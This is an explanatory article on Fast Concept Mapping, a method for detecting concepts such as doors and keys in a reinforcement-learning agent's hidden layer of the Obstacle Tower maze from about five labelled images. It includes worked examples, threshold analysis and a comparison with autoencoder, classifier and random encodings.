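# Reading Concepts Such as Doors and Keys from a Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Hidden Layers with Few Labelled Examples

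## What does it mean to find a concept inside a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action and gets back a number called the reward, and then the cycle repeats. Training adjusts the agent so that its choices bring in more reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on the current observation. Today the policy is usually an artificial neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps.

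An agent that learns to find its way through a building by camera receives only pixels, with no word such as "door" attached. But it can hardly get around without responding to doors in some way, so it is reasonable to expect that some numbers inside its network change when a door comes into view. Part of interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, is finding those numbers and matching them to a word. *Fast Concept Mapping* (Clay, König and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that does this with about five example images per word, and showed better-than-chance detection of one kind of door from a single example image.

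### The Obstacle Tower

Their agent moves through a simulated 3D maze, which *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) introduced as a test for reinforcement learning. The maze is a tower of up to 100 floors, and the agent starts on floor zero and can only go up. Each floor has at least a starting room and an end room, and any rooms between them may hold obstacles, enemies, a puzzle or a key. The attempt ends when time runs out or when the agent falls into a pit or touches an enemy. Software generates the floor plans, so they can differ from tower to tower and an agent cannot rely on a memorised route.

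A handful of objects matter for getting anywhere:

- Green doors are the ordinary ones, between one room and the next.
- Level doors carry a yellow arrow and lead to the next floor.
- Key doors open only for an agent that holds a key.
- Keys lie in some of the rooms, occasionally a long way from the door they open.
- Blue time orbs add time to the clock.

Keys become necessary at level 5 and box-pushing puzzles at level 10, according to Clay's project page, *Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment*.

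None of these objects has a fixed appearance. The tower comes in five visual themes (Ancient, Moorish, Industrial, Modern and Future) with different textures and shapes, and the direction, strength and colour of the light also vary. A person recognises a door in all of them, but networks often fail to. Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020), in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, trained an agent on three themes and then tested it on new towers. It reached floor 6 on average in the three familiar themes and about floor 1 in the two unfamiliar ones. Changes to the walls and floors, rather than the doors, may explain some of that drop, but it is still a reason not to assume that a network which handles doors in training has anything inside it that corresponds to "door" in general.

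The tower can pay a reward of 1 for each completed floor and 0.1 for opening a door or picking up a key. These rewards give the agent a hint by singling out the objects a researcher may later want to find. Clay and colleagues switched them off and instead used a curiosity reward, which the agent earned by reaching situations that a second network predicted badly.

### One picture on its way through the network

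At each step the agent receives a colour picture of 168 by 168 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 84,672 numbers in total. The network first passes these numbers through two convolutional layers, the first with 16 small filters and the second with 32. Each layer slides its filters across its input and records how well each filter's pattern matches at each spot. The output then goes through two dense layers of 256 neurons, where every neuron takes input from all the outputs of the previous layer.

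A neuron is a small formula that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers, and the list of activations in one hidden layer for one input is the encoding of that input. Clay and colleagues looked at the last hidden layer before the choice of action, where each encoding in their experiment is a list of 256 numbers. If x is the input picture and f is everything the network does up to that layer, the encoding is h = f(x).

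The network uses the encoding to compute probabilities for four choices: walk forward, backward or not at all; turn the body left, right or not at all; turn the camera left, right or not at all; and jump or stay on the ground. The agent takes one option from each, which allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. The simulated body then moves, and the network receives a picture of the new view.

The agent also receives a short list of facts from the game, including the time left and the number of keys it holds. Clay and colleagues left that list aside and analysed only the encoding of the picture. Although the list counts the keys the agent holds, no part of the agent's input marks a key lying on the floor in front of it.

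Two features of this design make the encoding a good place to search. The picture can affect the choice of action only through those 256 numbers. There are also about 330 pixel values for each number in the encoding, so the network has to discard much of the picture, and training determines what it keeps. Because the network has no memory, each encoding depends only on the current picture, so a researcher can study the pictures one at a time, in any order.

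### Concepts, readouts and the price of a label

In this line of work, a concept is a property of the input that a person can name and mark as present or absent, such as "a key is visible" or "a level door is visible". The definition is deliberately minimal and implies nothing about understanding. A person has to decide borderline cases, such as whether a door seen edge-on at the far end of a dark room counts as visible, and a different decision makes a slightly different concept. Pictures that contain the concept are positive examples, and the rest are negative examples.

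A readout is any rule that uses an encoding to judge whether the concept is present. For example, "report a key whenever neuron 17 is above 0.5" is a readout, though probably an inaccurate one. A probe is a readout fitted to labelled encodings. The researcher runs labelled pictures through the trained network, records the encoding of each, and fits a second, much smaller model to predict the label from the encoding. The trained network stays frozen because the aim is to find out what it learned without labels. If its weights could also change, a good result might only mean that the network can learn about keys from labels.

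Clay and colleagues' fast concept mapping builds its readout from pairs of neurons that are active together in the positive examples. It needs no negative examples to define a concept.

All such methods can find only concepts that someone has already thought of and defined well enough to label, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note of probes in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. If the agent sorts its pictures by a distinction that people have no word for, a probe for keys and doors will miss it.

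Labelling examples of a single concept can take substantial human effort, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Pictures are much faster to produce than to label. Juliani and colleagues timed the simulator at 70 to 100 steps a second on a cloud machine, depending on the floor, which gives at least 250,000 pictures an hour, not counting the agent's own computing time. A person who labels one picture every second gets through 3,600 in an hour. A student team that won a competition for agents in the game Minecraft wanted a classifier for what was in the picture, such as whether there was a mountain. According to Columbia Engineering, its members went through more than 200 videos and made 88,000 annotations by hand, which would take about 24 hours at one a second.

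Simulators allow some shortcuts in labelling. *Data from Neural Network Training in the Obstacle Tower Environment* (Clay, 2020) describes labelling the training images for its comparison networks automatically, then cross-checking the labels by hand. A robot's camera feed doesn't allow this shortcut because it doesn't come with a list of the objects in view.

Labels can also go into the agent from the start. Alex Nichol won the 2019 Obstacle Tower competition with an agent that climbed 19.4 floors on average, compared with about 15 for people new to video games. Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge Winners and Open Source Release* explains that Nichol first trained a separate classifier to recognise boxes, doors and other objects, then fed its outputs for the last 50 steps to the agent. This result does not show whether an agent without the classifier would have learned to tell doors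 from walls in a form that a person could pick out afterwards.

### Where the idea came from

The method's name comes from child psychology. In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) wanted to know how much a three-year-old learns from hearing a new word once. They chose "chromium" as a name for olive green and asked nursery-school teachers to use it in ordinary conversation. A teacher setting up for snacks, for example, might ask a child for the chromium tray, not the red one. Seven to ten days later, in another room and with another adult, the nineteen children were tested on what they had retained. Carey and Bartlett called the quick, partial learning at a first encounter "fast mapping" and the slow process of completing it "extended mapping".

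The result was weaker than its fame suggests. Asked to point to the chromium colour, 8 of the 19 children chose olive, but so did 30 per cent of a control group that had never heard the word, and the difference was not statistically significant. About half the children had learned something about the word, such as that chromium is a colour or that olive has its own name. After two more exposures ten weeks later, only one child had fully learned it. Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, makes the same point and adds that much of the 1978 paper dealt with extended mapping, which later researchers largely neglected.

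Clay and colleagues adopted the more optimistic reading, that a single exposure can be enough for a child to remember a word a week later. They asked whether a network would show something similar if it was trained more like an infant, first exploring for a long time without labels and only then learning a few names for things. Carey and Bartlett cite a dissertation by Rice that fits this idea better than the chromium trays do. Rice worked with eleven children of the same age who knew no colour words. These children needed 85 attempts on average to learn to say "red" when shown red objects, and four of them still could not keep red and green apart after 1,000 attempts. Quick learning therefore depended on some prior knowledge, but children who already knew only one or two colour words did as well with "chromium" as children who knew nine.

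Unlike a child who learns a word, the agent in fast concept mapping does not change. It never encounters the word "key", and its network stays the same when a researcher attaches that label to a pattern of activations, so the fast learner, if there is one, is the readout.

Clay was presenting the approach by October 2020. Numenta's announcement of a guest talk that month, *Viviane Clay on Sparse and Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment* (2020), mentions ongoing work on extracting concepts from sets of activations that occur together. The talk also covered an earlier agent, which had learned from the tower's own rewards. The preprint on fast concept mapping is dated 4 February 2021. In January 2024, *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* published the work of the same four researchers under a new title, *Development of Few-Shot Learning Capabilities in Artificial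 Neural Networks* (Clay, Pipa and colleagues, 2024). "Few-shot" is the usual term in machine learning for learning from a few labelled examples.

### Present, findable, used

When a readout identifies keys correctly in most new pictures, saying that the agent "knows about keys" combines three separate questions: whether the information is in the encoding, whether a few labels are enough to find it, and whether the agent acts on it.

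The presence of information is, on its own, weak evidence that the network represents a concept. The picture already contains the information, since a person can see the key. Because the network computes the encoding from the picture, the encoding can preserve or lose that information but cannot add any. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between encoding and concept, which is how much knowing the encoding reduces uncertainty about the label. In symbols, I(h; c) = H(c) − H(c | h), where h is the encoding, c is the label and H is uncertainty. Such a probe could succeed by recognising the key itself from whatever traces of the picture survive in the 256 numbers. This is a good reason to prefer simple readouts, because they can do less of the recognition themselves and so more of their success is due to the network.

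Finding the information with five labels requires more. Pictures with a key must share a pattern of activations that the other pictures lack, and the pattern must be clear enough to show up in a handful of examples. Clay and colleagues acknowledge this condition, but it makes their failures ambiguous. If five labels do not yield a working detector for keys, the agent may never have learned to represent keys, or it may represent them in a form that this readout misses.

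Information about a concept can be available inside an agent without the agent using it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers can successfully train probes on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output, and they recommend treating a probe's success as a hypothesis. Pleines and colleagues trained an agent whose input included whether it held a key, so we know without a probe that this information was available. The agent still tried to get through locked doors without a key, sometimes trying the same door many times. It also seemed at times to ignore a nearby key in full view.

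Yet this agent solved a hard version of the key puzzle, which requires two precisely timed jumps, in about a third of its attempts in the Industrial and Modern themes (and never in the Ancient one), so keys made some difference to it. Researchers cannot tell from watching the agent which activations produced the jumps or the blunders. To find out, they have to change activations on purpose and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

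## How does fast concept mapping turn five labelled images into a detector?

Fast concept mapping (FCM) takes its pairs of neurons from a few labelled pictures, but it also needs a larger set of unlabelled pictures. The calculation uses only counting and adding, so a person could do it on paper for a very small network.

A layer of 256 neurons has 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 possible pairs, and the main version of the method keeps only ten of them to define a concept.

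### The procedure in six steps

In the formulas below, hᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i for picture x.

1. Decide which neurons are active. Neuron i counts as active if the absolute value of its activation is above that neuron's own average, mᵢ. So aᵢ(x) = 1 if |hᵢ(x)| > mᵢ, and aᵢ(x) = 0 otherwise.
2. Connect every pair of active neurons in each labelled picture. For neurons i and j, the connection is aᵢ(x) · aⱼ(x), which is 1 only if both are active.
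3. Add up the connections over the labelled pictures. The count for a pair is cᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x) · aⱼ(x). With five examples, it lies between 0 and 5.
4. Keep the N pairs with the highest counts and divide each count by the total of the N counts. The results are the weights wᵢⱼ, which sum to 1. N is the pattern complexity.
5. For a new picture, add up the weights of the kept pairs that are active. This gives the evidence, E(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · aᵢ(x) · aⱼ(x), a number between 0 and 1.
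6. Report the concept if the evidence reaches the evidence threshold.

Clay and colleagues mainly used N = 10 and a threshold of 20%. In their illustration of the method, six of the ten pairs are active in a new picture and the evidence is 0.66. The evidence would have been 0.60 if all ten pairs had equal weights, but the six active pairs had slightly more weight because they had appeared in more of the examples.

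The first step discards most of the detail by turning 256 decimal numbers into 256 yes-or-no values. Each neuron has its own cutoff because activations can differ greatly in scale from one neuron to another. Suppose one neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 0.2 and another's from 3 to 5. With a shared cutoff of 1, the first would never count as active and the second always would, so neither could help tell pictures apart.

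A neuron's own average is a fairly low threshold. If its activations spread evenly around the average, the neuron counts as active in about half of all pictures, even if those activations barely vary. The rule works better for a neuron that usually outputs 0. If it outputs 1 for ten pictures out of a hundred and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.1, so it counts as active in exactly those ten.

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), a study of networks that classify photographs, used a much stricter cutoff, counting a filter as active only where its response was among the top 0.5% of all its responses. With a cutoff like that, FCM would have almost no pairs of active neurons to count, because if each of 256 neurons were active in 0.5% of pictures, the average picture would have only 1.3 active neurons.

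The evidence formula has no negative weights, so an extra active neuron can never lower the evidence. This means FCM cannot rule out a door using a neuron that is active only when no door is in view. A picture that pushed all 256 neurons above their averages would score 1 for every concept.

### Three pictures by hand

Suppose three labelled pictures of a door activate neurons {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5}, respectively, in a small network. The pair 1-2 is active in all three pictures, the pairs 1-3 and 2-3 are active in two, and five other pairs (1-4, 2-4, 1-5, 2-5 and 3-5) are active in one each.

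With N = 3, FCM keeps 1-2, 1-3 and 2-3. Their counts add up to 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, so their weights are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. New pictures then score as follows.

| Active neurons in the new picture | Kept pairs that are active | Evidence | Result at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | all three | 1.00 | door |
| 1, 2, 6 | 1-2 | 0.43 | door |
| 1, 3 | 1-3 | 0.29 | door |
| 1, 4, 5 | none | 0 | no door |

A threshold of 20% is lenient. In the third row, FCM reports a door even though neuron 2, which was active in every example, is inactive. Any one of the three pairs is enough. Exactly two pairs can't be active, because two pairs involve all three neurons, which makes the third pair active too. The only possible scores are therefore 0, 0.29, 0.43 and 1, so every threshold from 1% to 28% gives the same detector.

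How lenient FCM is also depends on N. If FCM kept all eight pairs, the counts would add up to 12, and the pair 1-3 would have a weight of 2/12, or 0.17. The picture {1, 3} would then fall short of 20%, but the picture {1, 2, 6} would still pass, with 0.25.

N = 2 causes a different problem, because the pairs 1-3 and 2-3 tie for second place behind 1-2. If FCM happens to keep 1-3, a new picture {1, 3} scores 0.40 and {2, 3} scores 0, although nothing in the examples justifies treating them differently.

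### What a single labelled picture can do

With one example, every pair is tied. Suppose a picture of a door activates eight neurons. They form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, each with a count of 1, and FCM has to select ten of them. Because the counts are equal, the selection depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the software lists the pairs.

It also gives FCM no way to separate the door from its surroundings. Suppose neurons 1 to 3 respond to the door and neurons 4 to 8 respond to the room. Of the 28 pairs, three contain only door neurons, ten contain only room neurons and fifteen contain one of each. Each of the ten kept pairs gets a weight of 0.1, so a new picture needs two active pairs to reach 20%. If the ten pairs are drawn at random, a picture of the same room without the door, in which neurons 4 to 8 are still active, passes in 96% of draws. A picture of the door in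 a different room passes in only 28%, so the detector is better at detecting the room than the door.

If the door instead accounts for six of the eight neurons, the door in another room passes in nearly every draw. The empty room never passes, because its two neurons form only one pair. Clay and colleagues found that a single image was enough to detect one kind of door better than chance, which suggests that this kind of door accounts for a large share of the neurons that are above average when it is in view. It could also mean that such doors usually appear in similar surroundings, in which case the room neurons would help.

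Success with one example also depends on which example it is. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained an image classifier on one labelled satellite photograph per category. Accuracy ranged from below 50% to above 80%, depending on which photographs they drew. Unlike FCM, their method changes the network's weights, but the tied pairs can also make FCM's results vary from one example to the next.

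More examples help if they differ from each other. Suppose a second picture shows the door in another room and activates neurons 1 to 3, four new neurons and, by coincidence, room neuron 4. A third picture activates neurons 1 to 3 and five new ones. The three door pairs then have a count of 3, the three pairs that link neuron 4 to a door neuron have a count of 2, and 69 other pairs have a count of 1. With N = 10, FCM keeps the six pairs with counts above 1 and four of the 69. The ten counts add up to 9 + 6 + 4 = 19, so the door pairs provide 9/19, or 0.47, of the evidence.

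A door in a fourth room therefore passes. The first room without its door would pass only if its own pairs had filled all four leftover places, which happens in about one draw in 4,000. If all three pictures had shown the same door in the same room, all 28 pairs would still be tied, with counts of 3.

Varied examples also reduce the number of coincidental matches among the 32,640 candidate pairs. Suppose a neuron unrelated to doors is active in 30% of pictures, independently of the others. Two such neurons are then active together in 9% of pictures. If the whole layer behaved like this, about 24 unrelated pairs would be active in all of three examples and would tie with the best door pairs. With five examples, the expected number drops to 0.2. But if each neuron is active in half of all pictures, which a cutoff at the average allows, about 32 unrelated pairs are active in all five examples,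 and the expected number falls below one only with eight examples. Real neurons are not independent, so these figures explain only roughly why FCM suits a network whose neurons are mostly inactive.

### Why pairs, and how many

A simpler method would count single neurons, but a single neuron can respond to more than one kind of object. On the project page *Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment*, Clay picks out the neuron in an earlier agent's picture encoding that best tracks the agent's estimate of future reward. Its activation spikes when the agent goes through a level door or obtains another reward, and many of the pictures that activate it contain doors or blue orbs. A door detector based on this neuron alone would also respond to orbs.

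Fong and Vedaldi found the same kind of sharing in image classifiers. Most concepts needed several filters, and many filters helped encode several concepts. Combinations beat the best single filter even for colours, by up to four times. They also point out that a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are things for the network to distinguish, so some of them must share filters.

A pair counts as active only when both of its neurons are active, which makes it more selective than either neuron alone. If a neuron is active in 90% of pictures with a door and 30% of the others, the ratio is three to one. Two such neurons, if they are independent, are both active in 81% of pictures with a door and 9% of the others, or nine to one. For three, the figures are 73% and 2.7%, or 27 to one. Adding neurons makes false alarms rarer, but the combination also misses more doors.

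If FCM used single neurons instead of pairs in the worked example, it would keep neurons 1, 2 and 3 with weights of 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8, and a new picture in which only neuron 3 was active would pass with a score of 0.25. If it used triplets, the pictures {1, 2, 6} and {1, 3} would both score 0. A layer of 256 neurons also has about 2.8 million triplets, so a few examples leave many more ties than with pairs. Clay and colleagues compared single neurons, pairs and triplets, and used pairs for their main experiments.

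Increasing N beyond two pairs had little effect. One likely reason is that the pairs can share neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so a pattern of ten pairs may contain no more information than a list of five neurons. Another likely reason is that neurons tend to rise and fall together. In the earlier agent's encodings, 20 directions accounted for 86% of the variation across all 256 neurons, according to the project page. If many neurons change together, later pairs mostly repeat the information in the first few.

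Two pairs involve at most four neurons, which seems very few compared with what Fong and Vedaldi found. As they used more filters to judge whether a photograph contained a concept, performance levelled off at about 50 filters for most kinds of concept and about 15 for scenes. But they fitted their weights on over 60,000 labelled photographs, enough that even a weakly informative filter can improve performance. With five labels, FCM can hardly distinguish a weakly informative pair from a coincidence. The small effect of N could therefore mean that the maze's objects have simple codes, or only that five examples are too few to make use of more complicated ones.

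### Where to set the threshold

The threshold matters more than N does. A low threshold catches most doors but raises more false alarms. Two standard measures describe the trade-off. Recall is the share of pictures with the concept that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. In Clay and colleagues' tests, F1 was best with a threshold of 10 to 20%.

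An invented example shows how so little evidence can be enough. Suppose FCM has kept the ten pairs formed by five neurons, giving each pair a weight of 0.1. Half of the pictures have a door. Each neuron is active in 70% of the pictures with a door and 20% of those without one. Within each group of pictures, the neurons are active independently of one another.

| Threshold | Active neurons needed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
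|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 of 5 | 97% | 79% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 3 of 5 | 84% | 94% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 4 of 5 | 53% | 99% | 0.69 |
| 100% | 5 of 5 | 17% | nearly 100% | 0.29 |

A threshold of 20% of pairs amounts to a majority vote among the five neurons, because two active neurons form only one of the ten pairs, while three form three. A threshold of 50% requires four active neurons, which rarely happens when each neuron responds to only 70% of doors.

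The best threshold would be higher if the neurons were active more often both with and without a door. If they were active 90% of the time with a door and 30% without, instead of 70% and 20%, the 50% threshold would do slightly better than the 20% one, with an F1 of 0.94 against 0.92. So the low optimum that Clay and colleagues found is what one would expect if the neurons in a pattern respond to many pictures of the concept but far from all.

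This is also partly because F1 doesn't count correct reports that a door is absent. If half of the pictures have a door, a detector that always reports one has an F1 of 0.67, almost as high as the F1 for the 50% threshold in the table. Someone who wants few false alarms, for example to collect a clean set of door pictures, should choose a higher threshold than the one that maximises F1.

### The data behind the five labels

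Five labelled images are enough to define a concept but not to choose the threshold. FCM uses only positive examples, and on those the lowest threshold always scores best, because a detector that accepts every image finds every door. A researcher could build the pattern from four of the examples, test it on the fifth and repeat this for each example in turn. That would give a crude estimate of recall, in steps of 20 percentage points, but would not measure false alarms. Clay and colleagues needed many more labelled images, with and without the concept, to find that F1 peaks at 10 to 20%.

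This is a common weakness of research on learning from few examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that earlier studies had used many extra labelled examples to choose settings and prompt wording. When they made these choices using only the few examples the model was meant to learn from, the results were on average slightly better than with random choices and much worse than with choices based on the extra examples. They concluded that the earlier work had significantly overestimated what language models could learn from a few examples.

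Luo and colleagues describe the same problem in image classification and call it the "validation set illusion". They drew ten tasks from one collection of satellite photographs, each with the same categories and one example per category. The best settings differed between tasks, with one learning rate varying by a factor of 25, so settings carried over from one task would often have been wrong for the next.

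FCM probably suffers less from this than the methods they tested, because it has only two settings, N has little effect, and any threshold from 10 to 20% works well. Luo and colleagues argue that a good method for few examples should tolerate badly chosen settings, and FCM seems to do so, at least in the maze where Clay and colleagues tuned it. A researcher working with a different agent has to assume that 20% will work or label enough images to check.

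Combining several settings may avoid the need to choose one. Luo and colleagues combined the predictions of classifiers with different settings, which needs no extra labels. On the satellite photographs, nine individual settings gave average accuracies between 42% and 71%, and the combination reached 71%. One could similarly run FCM with several thresholds and values of N and combine the predictions, though the combination would still raise too many false alarms if all the thresholds were too low.

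The second hidden requirement is each neuron's average activation, which has to come from a broad sample of what the agent sees. Five pictures are far too few to estimate it. If they all show a door, the estimate is also biased, because neurons that respond to doors would have high averages and might not count as active when a door appears. For the earlier agent, Clay published the hidden-layer activations for 4,000 test images. With that many independent images, the typical error in a neuron's average is under 2% of the neuron's standard deviation, compared with 45% for five images.

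These pictures need no labels, and the simulator can produce 4,000 of them in about a minute. They need to resemble the pictures the detector will later be used on. If they all come from brightly lit floors, the averages may be wrong for dark floors, and this would change which neurons count as active, whatever the concept.

### A consistent and distinctive code

FCM can work only if the concept's code is consistent, meaning that different pictures of the concept activate many of the same pairs, and distinctive, meaning that other pictures mostly do not activate those pairs. The examples give FCM some evidence of consistency, because inconsistent pairs get low counts, but no evidence of distinctiveness. If a pair is active in most pictures of any kind, it will be active in most of the examples too, and FCM will keep it.

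The cutoff at each neuron's average gives partial protection, because a neuron that is always at the same high level never rises above its own average and so cannot enter a pattern. But two neurons that are each active half of the time, and always together, can easily enter one. A researcher could use the unlabelled pictures to measure how often each pair is active in general and give common pairs less weight, but FCM uses these pictures only to calculate the averages of single neurons.

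The earlier agent's encodings suggest that a detector for level doors might also respond to other objects. Clay sorted these encodings into six groups by similarity, without using labels. According to the project page, one group contained pictures in which the agent was about to walk through a door or reach an orb or a key, and it included most pictures of level doors. Other groups contained ordinary walking, or sharp turns and backward movement. That agent earned rewards for its progress in the tower, so its encodings may have reflected whether something rewarding was ahead as much as which object it was. Given five pictures of level doors, FCM could then select pairs that indicate a reward ahead, and keys and orbs would set off the detector. The agent in the FCM experiments had no such rewards, so the problem may be smaller there, but its curiosity reward could have led it to group pictures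 in some other way that doesn't match the names of objects.

A more recent method, "population averaging", makes a similar assumption about consistency. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) uses it to look for concepts in networks that process sequences, including large language models. The method records a layer's activations each time a labelled concept occurs and keeps the neurons whose activations always stay within a set tolerance of their mean. It then detects the concept whenever new activations of these neurons are close enough to those means.

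Unlike FCM, this method preserves activation levels and can use neurons that are reliably inactive. It is also stricter, because a single occurrence outside the tolerance excludes a neuron, whereas in FCM it would only lower a count. Wu and colleagues try 40 tolerances and choose the one that best separates occurrences of the concept from everything else in the training data, so their method needs negative examples.

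They warn that averaging works less well if the network has several codes for one concept in different contexts. The maze's visual themes could cause this. Suppose doors in the Ancient theme activate neurons 1, 2 and 3, doors in the Future theme activate neurons 7, 8 and 9, and the five labelled pictures include three Ancient doors and two Future ones. With N = 3, FCM keeps only the Ancient pairs, and every Future door scores 0. With N = 6, it keeps both sets, so an Ancient door scores 0.60 and a Future door scores 0.40. Both pass a 20% threshold, but the Future door would fail at 50%. FCM can therefore handle a concept that has two codes if the threshold is low, N is larger, and the labelled pictures include both codes.

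## Does the agent encode doors and keys as well as a network trained to detect them?

With five labelled examples per concept, FCM recognised most of the concepts Clay and colleagues tested almost as well from the agent's encoding as from the encoding of a network trained to detect objects using millions of labels. The exceptions were keys and key doors, which FCM recognised poorly from the agent's encoding. How much these results show about the agent depends on the networks in the comparison and on FCM, which can miss information that a better readout would find.

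### Four sources of encodings

Clay and colleagues applied the same readout to encodings from four sources. Three are networks with the same layers up to the 256-number encoding, but each was trained on a different task.

The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent acts for a while, and the algorithm then compares the reward that followed each action with an estimate made beforehand. Actions that turned out better than estimated become more likely, and actions that turned out worse become less likely. PPO also limits the size of each update. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is how much better than estimated the action turned out, training maximises the average of

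min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Pleines and colleagues, who used the same algorithm for their tower agent, started with ε = 0.2. With that setting, training has no incentive to raise an action's probability from 0.30 to more than 0.36 in one update. The updates adjust all the layers below the choice of action, so the encoding tends to keep whatever helps to choose actions that bring in reward.

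The autoencoder has a second half that redraws the picture from the 256 numbers. Training reduces the difference between the redrawn pixels and the real ones, so it needs no labels or actions. Small objects contribute little to this difference. A key that fills a square of 20 by 20 pixels covers 1.4% of the picture's 28,224 pixels, so an autoencoder that draws bare floor in its place can still get the rest of the picture right.

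The classifier's output layer uses the 256 numbers to predict which objects are in the picture. When a prediction doesn't match the label, training adjusts the whole network. The classifier's encoding is the benchmark because training shaped it to capture the distinctions that FCM then has to find.

For the fourth source, Clay and colleagues generated random binary vectors instead of using a network. These lists of zeros and ones have no connection to the pictures, so FCM can do no better than chance on average, and a good score would point to a fault in the test.

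### A reward for surprise

The agent's only reward came from a curiosity module, a separate piece of software that tries to predict the results of the agent's actions. The idea goes back to Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. After each step, the module does the following:

1. It turns the picture before the action, s, and the picture after it, s′, into two short lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′), called features.
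2. An inverse model guesses the action from the two lists. The inverse loss, L_I, measures how wrong the guess is.
3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action. The forward loss, L_F = ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², measures how far the prediction φ̂(s′) is from the real features.
4. The agent receives a reward proportional to the forward loss.

Suppose there are only two features and the forward model predicts (1.0, 0.2). If the agent walks along a corridor and the real features are (1.1, 0.2), the loss is 0.005. If a door opens onto an unfamiliar room and the real features are (0.2, 1.0), the loss is 0.64, or 128 times as much. The tower generates its floor plans, so the module has no general way to predict what is behind an unopened door, and opening doors can keep rewarding the agent long after walking along corridors has stopped doing so.

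The inverse model is meant to keep the agent from wasting time. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict how every leaf will move, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could keep watching a tree forever. The leaves do not help the inverse model predict the agent's action, so training does not push the features to encode them.

Clay and colleagues describe the curiosity reward as a weighted sum, with 0.2 for the forward loss and 0.8 for the inverse loss. In Pathak and colleagues' design, the reward is the forward loss alone, and the weights apply to the loss that trains the curiosity module, (1 − β)L_I + βL_F. When β = 0.2, the inverse loss is weighted by 0.8 and the forward loss by 0.2. Unity's *Training RewardSignals*, which documents the toolkit behind Clay's earlier agent, defines the reward the same way. It seems likely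 that the agent in the FCM experiments also earned its reward from the forward loss, and that 0.2 and 0.8 were the weights in the module's training loss.

The difference would affect the agent's behaviour. When an agent is pressed against a wall, walking forward and standing still can produce the same picture, so the inverse model cannot infer which one the agent did. A reward made up mostly of inverse loss would therefore encourage the agent to push against walls. Pathak and colleagues' curiosity-only agent in the shooting game Doom learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls, as one would expect from the forward loss.

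Their policy network and their curiosity module each have their own convolutional layers. In a design like this, FCM reads the policy network's encoding, not the module's features. The module affects that encoding only through the reward, which is a single number per step. Nothing trains the encoding's 256 numbers directly to predict the next picture or to recognise an action, so any information they contain about doors has to come from learning which actions lead to surprises.

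### About eight active neurons per picture

Clay and colleagues measured the agent's code over 8,400 frames and found that, on average, about 8 of the 256 neurons (3%) were active in each frame. A code in which only a small share of the neurons is active at a time is called sparse.

A sparse code can still distinguish a very large number of pictures, since there are about 400 trillion ways to choose 8 neurons out of 256. The average also doesn't show how activity is distributed across the neurons. If all neurons were active equally often, each would be active in about 260 of the 8,400 frames. The average could be the same if most neurons were never active and a few dozen accounted for all the activity.

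A sparse code helps FCM mainly by making coincidental pairs rare. If each neuron were active in 3% of pictures, independently of the others, only about 0.3 unrelated pairs would be active together in at least two of five examples. If half of the neurons were active at a time, the number would be about 12,000. A pair that appears in two of five examples is therefore worth attention only when the code is sparse.

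Sparsity alone doesn't show what a neuron represents. A neuron that is active in 3% of pictures may respond to level doors, or to a particular brightness in the upper left corner. The labelled test has to establish whether the few active neurons correspond to things a person would name.

### The test and its results

The test covered six concepts, including different kinds of doors and the key. For each concept, Clay and colleagues drew 100 random sets of five positive examples. They built an FCM pattern from each set and applied it to 250 images that contained the concept and 250 that did not. This gave 300,000 judgements for each source of encodings. Guessing would be right half the time.

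| Encoding | Task in training | Labels in training | Result with FCM and five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Find surprising situations | None | Close to the classifier overall, but poor on keys and key doors |
| Autoencoder | Redraw the picture | None | Worse than the agent on all six concepts |
| Classifier | Recognise objects | Millions | The yardstick |
| Random binary vectors | No training | None | Worse than the agent on all six concepts |

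Clay and colleagues give the accuracy for each concept in plots rather than in the text, but the ranking is still informative. The agent's encoding beats random vectors on all six concepts, so even its poor results for keys and key doors are better than what FCM gets from noise. It also beats the autoencoder on all six, which is more informative because the autoencoder has the same layers and also learned without labels. If any 256-number summary of the picture were good enough for FCM, the autoencoder should have done as well.

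The 100 sets of examples account for chance in the choice of the five images, but they do not show how much the result would change if the agent were retrained from scratch. Pleines and colleagues trained their tower agent three times with the same settings and reported high variance. A single final agent could finish all nine floors in one attempt and get stuck on the first in another, even in the same tower. They measured floors climbed, and encodings may be more stable than behaviour, but a comparison of two kinds of training ideally includes several networks of each kind.

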